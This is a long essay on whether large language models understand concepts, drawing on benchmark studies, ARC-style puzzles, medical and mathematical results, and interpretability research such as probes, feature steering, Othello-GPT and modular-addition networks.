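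The demand for prediction is the weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. No meteorologist can predict the weather on a particular day next year, but a program can generate a realistic year of weather. Similarly, a machine can give a sensible reply even if it can't predict which sensible reply a particular person would give.

Rapaport wrote that language models don't really understand, because they lack a real ability to remember, reason, plan and revise their beliefs. Unlike Searle's objection, this one is about abilities, so tests can provide evidence for or against it. Rapaport thinks nobody has shown that any of these abilities is beyond a computer.

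The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar prediction earlier, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that programs based on logic would fail because human thought doesn't follow a logical pattern. Landgrebe and Smith think he was right, and today's systems don't disprove his claim, because they learn from examples instead of being based on logic.

### Defining a concept and using it

A model that talks well about a concept may still be unable to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested for this gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by explaining why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

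The paper defines this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string in X as 1 if valid and 0 if not, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set S of strings in X such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it on all of X. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on all of S but not on all of X. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

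An exam made for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model can't misunderstand in ways that people don't. This resembles the problem of plus and quus, where a finite record of correct sums fits more than one function. Teachers can ignore quus because pupils don't make that mistake, but someone testing a machine has less reason to be confident that it won't.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

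| Model | Examples misclassified | Failures in producing examples | Failures in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These percentages count only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing would misclassify half the examples, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification figures to make guessing score 1. Their paper therefore gives 0.55 where the table has 28 percent.

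*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The writer also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, but those had not been doubled, so the failure rate on both tasks was 40 percent. The post's other objections are better. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so giving a correct definition is a poor test of understanding even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the same tasks to people. They say only that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes they list. The post's writer still takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

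The formal definition also doesn't allow for slips, such as forgetting to carry a digit when adding. If one wrong answer were enough to show a faulty interpretation, hardly anybody would count as understanding anything. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, and then it has no single function f to compare with f*.

To test for consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 in 31 percent. The figure was about 2 percent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If stable judgements are a sign that a model has a settled idea of a concept, these two models had one far more often, though R1's many editing failures suggest that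 the idea was sometimes wrong or that the model couldn't apply it.

In another test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded its answers. In at least 31 percent of cases, the model either answered wrongly or graded its answer wrongly, and o3-mini did no better than average. In one example, Claude imagined someone at a family reunion saying, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It correctly answered that the speaker and listener were third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

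### The same gap in later models

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later studies find similar gaps, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but answered only 27.5 percent of the applied questions correctly. Across the models tested, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on those stories and from about −1 to 8.5 on another set. Changes to the prompt or procedure closed part of the gap, so the models had some competence that they had not been using.

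*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for when a model fails. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. When a better prompt helps, that is evidence for the second explanation. People also have trouble using what they know. For example, most people who know the rules of chess can't play out several moves in their heads.

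*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models had trouble even with definitions. The researchers altered correct definitions of technical terms and asked models whether the results were right. No model noticed the problem in 69 of the altered definitions. Both models that reason before answering accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. One of these, a definition of a backup system, was missing the words "in a primary element", so it no longer specified what had to fail before the backup took over. Models sometimes noticed a problem while reasoning but then dismissed it.

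Some of these mistakes probably come from charitable reading. An engineer who knew the term might supply the missing words without noticing, as people overlook misprints. Such a slip isn't clear evidence that the engineer doesn't understand backup systems.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

A test-taker can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. Researchers study this with puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier collection in which each puzzle is about one simple idea, such as "inside" or "same".

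*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on these puzzles. The models had to give the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and people judged the rules. When the grids came as text, the best models often produced the right grid from a rule that relied on surface features, and they stated the intended idea less often than people did. When the grids came as images, the models solved far fewer puzzles, but many of their rules were right. Scoring only the grids therefore overestimated the models' abstract reasoning with text and underestimated it with images.

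Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and the grids use numbers to represent colours. If the largest shape has the highest colour number in every example, "keep the highest number" gives the same answers. But this shortcut would fail if somebody recoloured the grids, while the rule about size would still work, so a system that relies on the shortcut is less robust.

Stated rules aren't conclusive evidence either, because a model, like a person, may solve a puzzle one way and describe a different way. The human rules come from an earlier study that collected them only for puzzles people had solved, so the comparison leaves out what people were thinking when they failed.

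By March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 66 approaches to the ARC puzzles, had found that pattern matching and search produced impressive results, but that systems still had trouble combining simple ideas into new ones. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system for similar puzzles in which Gemini 3 Pro proposes a concept and GPT 5.2 writes code to apply it. If the result is wrong, Gemini can replace the concept with a related one. The researchers chose 17 puzzles, most of them hard for language models working alone, and gave the system up to five rounds on each. It solved nine, in 2.2 rounds on average. Seventeen puzzles are too few to give a precise success rate, but the result shows that models can solve some puzzles they first get wrong when they can test and revise their ideas.

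### Games that nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. This is relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's claim about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. They say that its success depended on engineers putting the game into a form it could use, and that such software can't discover the rules of an arbitrary activity.

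*Tycho* (2026) reports on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that plays these games by writing a program to simulate each one and revising it when a prediction is wrong. In one game, six rules shown on 12 panels translate cyan symbols into pink ones and pink ones into yellow. The player must rearrange the panels so that a given cyan string becomes a pink string that in turn becomes a fixed yellow one. The agent's program worked out the pink string and searched through the possible arrangements. In another example, the agent had to fill two sockets and did so in 45 actions, against a baseline of 132. The last part of its plan needed no correction.

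In the translation game, the agent revised a single program from level to level, though it could have written a separate one for each. A program that uses the same parts for several levels is closer to a short model than to a list of solutions. Queloz and Beckmann use this difference to separate understanding from memorised competence.

Clearing a level is weaker evidence by itself. *Tycho* cites an audit by Kamradt that found three recurring failures: models noticed a local effect without working out the general rule, assumed that a new game worked like a familiar one, or cleared a level without learning anything they could use on the next. The two examples suggest that an agent can avoid such failures, but they don't show how often it does. Somebody had still packaged the game, so the result only partly answers Landgrebe and Smith.

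Playing games is also only part of understanding what a game is. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models and people judge how fair and fun more than 100 new board games would be. Models that reason before answering generally agreed with people more than other models did. But as models came closer to the mathematically correct answer on fairness, they agreed with people less. Scoring models only by agreement with people would therefore have given some of them lower scores for more accurate fairness judgments.

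### Diagnosing illness and understanding health

In medicine, the best systems now do better than many doctors at some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they gave an answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports these results:

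| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. The format is a better test than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to choose what information to gather. But the cases were simulated, and the task was to diagnose a patient, not to judge whether someone with well-controlled diabetes, or a 30-year-old woman who can't conceive and doesn't want to, is healthy.

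OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) comes a little closer. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and a grading program scores a model's last reply in each against criteria that doctors wrote. A model might earn points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to respond to this kind of emergency with a routine question. In OpenAI's first results, o3 earned 60 percent of the available points and the older GPT-4o earned 32 percent. The criteria cover whether advice is accurate, clear and suited to the user. A model, like most doctors, could meet them all without being able to explain why Boorse and Nordenfelt disagree.

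Both tests therefore give strong evidence about how well models sort cases and some evidence about how well they give reasons. They give little evidence about disputed cases, which have no agreed answer to mark against. An examiner could still test these by changing one detail at a time, such as the supply of insulin, and marking whether the model's verdicts are consistent.

### Words that describe the senses

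Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared how people and models from OpenAI and Google rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings matched people's well on features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. They matched less well on how strongly people experience what the word refers to through the senses, and worst on how it involves parts of the body such as the hands and feet. Models that had also learned from images did better on questions about sight. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, also cite evidence that models without such grounding struggle with sensory and motor features, but note that researchers don't agree on which kinds of meaning text alone can convey.

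*The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds that models also differ from people on abstract concepts, which nobody can see or smell. It repeats two earlier experiments in which people listed the properties that an abstract word brought to mind. In both experiments, which used different words and participants, models drew on different kinds of properties than people did. The study used language models to sort the properties into categories, which may have affected the result. It also found that some of the models' internal states matched people better than the models' answers did.

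A difference in associations probably matters more for health than for addition, since two people who associate quite different things with "addition" can agree on every sum and every use of it. Such a difference is evidence of a difference in competence only if it leads to different judgments or inferences.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a stricter test because a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows the rules of logic, so a proof that only sounds convincing will fail. If no one had solved the problem before, the solution also can't have been in the training data.

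One such problem is about invariant subspaces. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, and any linear transformation of ordinary space likewise maps some line or plane through the centre into itself. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every linear transformation that stretches things by no more than some fixed factor has a similar property in a certain space with infinitely many dimensions. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that proves the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, one of Anthropic's internal models found the counterexample, the company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

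On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-written proof about another famous question, how few steps it takes to multiply two large tables of numbers. For tables of n by n numbers, the school method takes about n³ steps. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, according to OpenAI's result, the best possible method for very large tables takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Outside researchers have since re-proved that the faster method works, and the November paper adds a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion and n^2.25 is about 5.6 million, although a faster method may save steps only on much larger tables.

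Nobody could find such a proof by generating text at random and letting a checker discard the failures. By Shannon's estimate of about five bits a word, there are roughly 2^12500, or 10^3763, plausible texts of 2,500 words (about five pages). The model must have been able to distinguish promising steps from useless ones. By Brandom's standard, which equates understanding with mastering inferences, that ability is very good evidence that the model understood the concepts it used.

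Companies announce their successes but seldom their failed attempts, so the proofs do not show how reliably a model can do this. A person also has to compare the formal definitions with what mathematicians mean, because a checker can't. Thurston would have asked whether the proofs help people see why the results are true, which a checker can't determine either. Ross would deny that the machine had reasoned at all, as he denied that a calculator adds. But anyone who expected computers to fail at original work with abstract concepts now has to explain these results.

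### Contamination, brittleness and human error

Memorised answers are a serious worry for tests that have been on the internet for years. One such test is the false-belief task, in which a child watches somebody put an object in one place and leave, sees another person move it, and has to say where the first person will look. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on such tasks in a study that used published material, which it had probably seen in training. On a new set of questions about mental states, it did about ten percentage points worse than people in every task. In another study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. So memorisation may have raised GPT-4's original score, but it can't explain all of its ability.

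Even a new question may resemble old ones closely enough for a model to answer it with a shallow pattern. Tomer Ullman tested this by changing a familiar story in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she expected chocolate. He concluded that such models probably did not understand other minds.

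Pi and colleagues examined why models made these mistakes, and their results weaken Ullman's conclusion. Many of the errors disappeared when they spelled out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Those models could work out what a character would believe from what she saw, but they had not connected transparency with seeing. This is still a failure of competence, but it involves a different concept from the one Ullman was testing. Researchers who change a test question therefore need to find out which part of it caused the failure.

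People also fail when a familiar pattern misleads them. Casto and colleagues give the example "More people have been to Russia than I have", which many readers accept before they notice that it makes no sense. The researchers think that the brain's language system produces only a shallow grasp of a sentence, and that deeper understanding requires other parts of the brain, which people don't always use. Someone half-listening to a story can make suitable remarks without following it. Such people do better when they pay attention, so we don't usually conclude that they can't understand language.

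*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) similarly finds that people misgeneralise rules in puzzles like those in ARC. It contrasts AI models with people, who can often give a coherent explanation after a few examples. It also cites an Apple study in which models failed completely at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once these became complex enough. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Most people who fully understand the puzzle would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. A fair comparison would give people the same task and tools, with no extra chances to correct themselves.

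The same standard sometimes counts against models. People who can explain a rhyme scheme seldom fail to recognise a rhyme, so GPT-4o's failure was a real weakness that an exam designed for people would not have revealed. Occasional basic mistakes are a concern even when average performance is high, as they would be in a surgeon.

Tests can show that a system is competent across the range of cases they cover, and new or altered cases can show that it isn't relying on memorised answers or a particular shortcut, but no number of tests covers every case. The physical limits on lookup tables rule out Block's machine, but they don't rule out a system that understands most of a concept and fills the gaps with surface patterns. To find such gaps without waiting for a failure, researchers would need to know how the system reaches its answers.

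## What inside a model could count as a concept

Researchers can record every number in the long series of calculations that produces a language model's answers. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a living brain. But researchers still have difficulty working out what the numbers stand for, if anything.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. At this stage, "bank" gets the same list whether the text is about money or rivers.

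The vectors pass through many layers, each of which adds something to them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two kinds of layer. An attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier token, and the better the two match, the more information it copies from that earlier token. If "mud" and "fish" came earlier, the vector for "bank" moves towards the riverbank meaning. A multilayer perceptron works on one token's vector at a time. It combines what attention has collected and adds associated information, such as the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

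These vectors are bit strings too. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. It is worth testing whether some of the model's states function as concepts do in a person's thinking. This doesn't require claiming that such a string is itself an understanding of health.

### How researchers find features

A vector of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, and a vector of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A feature is usually a direction in that space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a three-neuron network whose average activity on text about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). To score a new text for cats, a researcher can multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number and add the results. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, while activity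 of (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08.

To build a simple linear probe, researchers usually collect texts with and without some property, then look for weights w and a constant b such that w · x + b is positive when the model's activity x comes from a text with the property and negative otherwise. The choice of texts matters because if one set mentions politicians and the other mentions no people, the direction given by w may correspond to people in general rather than politicians.

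A probe can find only the features that researchers choose to look for. To find others, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity of one of the model's layers using many more units than the layer has. A penalty keeps most of these units at or near zero. The researchers then read the texts that activate each unit most and try to identify what those texts have in common. The extra units are necessary because models seem to store more features than they have neurons, by representing them as almost perpendicular directions. A single neuron can therefore contribute to dozens of features.

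Researchers sometimes label these features wrongly. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. It also reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found interpretable features even in networks with random, untrained connections. A feature with a plausible label is therefore only a candidate for a concept.

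### Three tests and the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use this feature to illustrate three tests.

One test is whether the feature responds to the same thing in different forms. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text in several languages and to photographs. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have passed this test, so a second test is whether the feature is specific to its target. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to some similar things, but its strongest responses were only to the bridge itself.

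The remaining test is steering, in which researchers change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge, with a beautiful orange colour and sweeping cables. Without the change, it answered that it was an AI and had no physical form.

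Steering shows that the feature affects the output rather than merely accompanying it. But a person who understands what the bridge is doesn't conclude that she is a bridge, and a feature that only made bridge-related words more likely might have a similar effect. A stricter test is whether changing a feature leads the model to conclusions that would be correct if the new content were true.

### Features for more abstract things

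Claude 3 Sonnet also had a feature for transit infrastructure, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. These don't look alike, so the feature must depend on something more general than appearance. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found an eye feature that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

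Many models contain induction heads, attention mechanisms that complete repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, an induction head makes "Jordan" more likely to follow. Feucht and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. Copying tokens doesn't help with translation because the words in the two languages differ, so a head that does help must copy something the words share.

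According to Anthropic's summary of a July 2026 paper, relayed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Also in 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that single neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this solid work but warns against comparing the figure directly with earlier, much lower ones.

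If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to find features without a sparse autoencoder. But even if a neuron has one main function, that function may not match any human concept, so researchers would need to apply the same three tests to each neuron.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz, who also developed the compression account of understanding, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in a model:

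| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Features that go together as a matter of fact | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A method for adding any two numbers |

The most detailed evidence for the middle tier comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on records of the board game Othello that listed only moves, such as E3 and D3. The researchers never gave the model the board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. It did so even in games with an opening they had left out of its training, and such games make up a quarter of all possible ones.

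In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so knowing which moves are legal requires tracking the whole board. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity, with errors as low as 1.7 percent. These probes were complicated and nonlinear, so a sceptic could say that they had worked out much of the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that simple linear probes are almost perfectly accurate when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than "black" or "white".

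Both teams also altered the model's record of the board, for example by changing the colour of one disc. The model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This meets the stricter test that the Golden Gate feature did not meet, because the moves followed correctly from a false premise.

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, and suggested that simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. Othello has only 64 squares, with three possible states each, so keeping track of the board doesn't show that a model could keep track of something as complex as a hospital ward.

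### A network that learned to add

For the top tier, Beckmann and Queloz rely on a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock face, except that the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained the network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, without giving it the rule, and kept the rest for testing.

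The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its score on the others rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. In this experiment, it happened only when training penalised strong connections, which favours simple, general methods over memorisation.

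Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method by examining the network's connections:

1. The network represents each number a as the angle 360° × a/113, using the angle's cosine and sine.
2. It combines the values for two numbers to get those for their sum, with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching formula for sines.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The score is highest when c is correct. Going once round the circle changes nothing, so 126 and 13 count as the same number.

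With a single circle, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well. The network therefore used five circles, on which the angles grow at different speeds, and added up the scores. Two circles are enough to show why this works. Suppose that the angles on one of them grow 20 times as fast as on the other:

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
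| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 12, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but only 13 does well on both.

The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the general method had formed before the test score jumped. For a while, the network contained both the general method and the memorised answers. The score reached its maximum as the penalty removed those answers.

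### Which function the network computes

Doubts about whether a machine can compute plus rather than quus usually rest on inputs that nobody has tested yet. A researcher can test this network on all 12,769 possible inputs. The outputs show which function it computes on those inputs, but a lookup table could produce the same outputs. Researchers have to examine the inside of the network to see that it uses one method for every input, with no part that checks whether a number is above some limit.

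However, the inside of the network doesn't determine which number each state stands for. Suppose we relabel every number n as 2n modulo 113, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4 and 57 becomes 1. Every sum remains correct. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. So nothing in the pattern of sums makes a particular state stand for 1 rather than 2. A state stands for 1 because of its connection with the written numeral "1" and the way people use that numeral.

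What the network does therefore has a definite structure, which Ross denied anything physical could have. Whether its states are about numbers is a separate question, as it was for the logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on how people read its voltages.

### Many mechanisms at once

Large models are less tidy. Claude 3.5 used several mechanisms at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total at about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and a third computed the last two digits, 95. Together they gave the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz call such a system a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

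This makes it harder to say which function a large model computes. A mixture of estimates and digit rules might match addition on every sum anyone has tried, then fail on longer numbers because one of its parts is too imprecise. Unlike the invented example of quus, this is a realistic way for a system to depart from addition.

Shallow mechanisms can also outweigh good ones. Some researchers found a mechanism in a model that follows the logical form of an argument, and others that respond to how plausible its content is. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being vegetations and vegetations being institutions than a similar one about apples being edible fruits. People also tend to judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, so the model may still have some grasp of logic. But a model that has a good mechanism won't necessarily rely on it.

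Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few specific inputs. The model got worse at reciting texts word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that memorised material and general methods are partly separate within a model.

Researchers are still far from a full description of any large model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into parts that people could understand. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written explanations reveal less about how they reached an answer. Hyperdimensional's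 *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Anthropic's Chris Olah as saying that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### How models' categories differ from people's

Even when a model has something like a concept, it may not group things as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with people. The human data came from classic psychology experiments in which people judged how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

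Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard method, to sort each model's vectors for these items into groups, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.60. The researchers then checked whether the vectors for typical items, such as "robin", were closer to the vector for the category name, "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's judgements of typicality was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

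So these models' vectors mostly separate birds from other things, but the distances between them don't show which birds people find typical. This is a real difference, but it may not make the models less competent. A model can use information that doesn't show up as the distance between two words' vectors, so it might still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. The researchers needed access to the models' vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

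They also argue that models compress more aggressively than people and lose some meaning as a result. To measure this, they add the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is to the spread of the items within each group:

I(X;C) + β × spread.

The models' groups got lower totals than the human categories, and the researchers count lower totals as more efficient. But they measured spread as distance between vectors, which k-means is designed to make small, so the human categories were at a disadvantage. The measure also differs from the one Queloz and Beckmann use for understanding, L(M) + L(D|M), which rewards a model for predicting data and not just for forming tight groups. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between their efficiency score and how well models did on a broad test of knowledge.

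### What would make a feature be about health

Suppose researchers found a feature that responded to descriptions of healthy newborns, marathon runners and ninety-year-olds in every language, and that changing the feature changed the model's judgements about patients. A sceptic could still say that the feature tracks how people write about health and has no connection with health itself.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, so the learner would never reach a meaning. Harnad proposed that some symbols must get their meaning from an ability to recognise things with the senses, and that others can then build on these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra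 is from the description "a horse with stripes".

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In their main example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

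This looks too strong as a claim about what a system can learn from form alone. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it learned the layout of the board and how each move changes it. It couldn't have learned that people play with round discs, but it learned what matters for playing the game. Many current models have also learned from images and from feedback on their actions, so the premise that a system learns from form alone doesn't apply to them.

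Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) offer another reply to the grounding problem, based on what a model's internal states are for. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive. A heart that stops has therefore failed at its function, whatever anybody thinks. Mollo and Millière argue that training also selects internal states for their effects. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a state selected for representing bridges is in error when it responds to something else.

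The best argument on Ross's side is that physics alone can't distinguish a broken adding machine from a working quus machine. But the modular-addition network's training history supplies a standard of correctness, because training kept the connections that led to correct sums. Feser could answer that people chose the training questions and marked the answers, so the standard still comes from them. That is true, but children also learn arithmetic from people who mark their answers, and nobody concludes from this that they can't add.

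It is less clear what training selects a health feature for. If a model has learned only to predict doctors' notes, and the notes call the runner with an undetected tumour healthy, a feature that classifies her as healthy helps the model predict correctly. The feature is mistaken only if its function is to track health. But if training also rewards the model for predicting which patients will fall ill, the same classification counts as an error, and training will tend to correct it. The more a model's success depends on what happens to patients, the stronger the case that its feature is about health and not just about notes.

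Ma and Narayanan hold that grounding requires consistent connections between symbols and something outside them, but not a body. An agent that runs code or sells software online gets feedback from an environment that doesn't depend on the agent's predictions. By this standard, a program that tracks patients' test results could ground the word "health" without feeling ill, although it might miss what illness is like.

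### Why abstract concepts are a special case

The Golden Gate Bridge can reflect light into a camera, so it can causally affect a feature in a model. Addition can't do this because it has no location and reflects no light. If having a concept required a causal connection with the thing itself, people couldn't have a concept of addition either.

People seem to acquire the concept of addition by counting objects, combining groups and learning how sums fit together. For pure arithmetic, how sums fit together may be almost all there is to grasp. The modular-addition network's method applies equally to numbers, hours on a 113-hour clock and turns of a wheel. Addition is abstract because it applies to many different things, so the method doesn't need to be about numbers in particular. The network's real limitation, like a pocket calculator's, is that it can't detect when a question about any of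 these things requires addition.

Health is abstract too, but it depends on bodies, so structure alone is not enough. The health of a person and the health of a forest are related to other concepts in much the same way, but they are about different things. A health feature would therefore need to be connected both to other concepts, such as disease, age and ability, and to facts about actual people. It would also have to pass the test of specificity, which is difficult because health so often appears in text alongside hospitals, exercise and diet. A feature that responded to gyms but not to a healthy man who never exercises would be about lifestyle rather than health.

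### Which networks can encode an abstract concept

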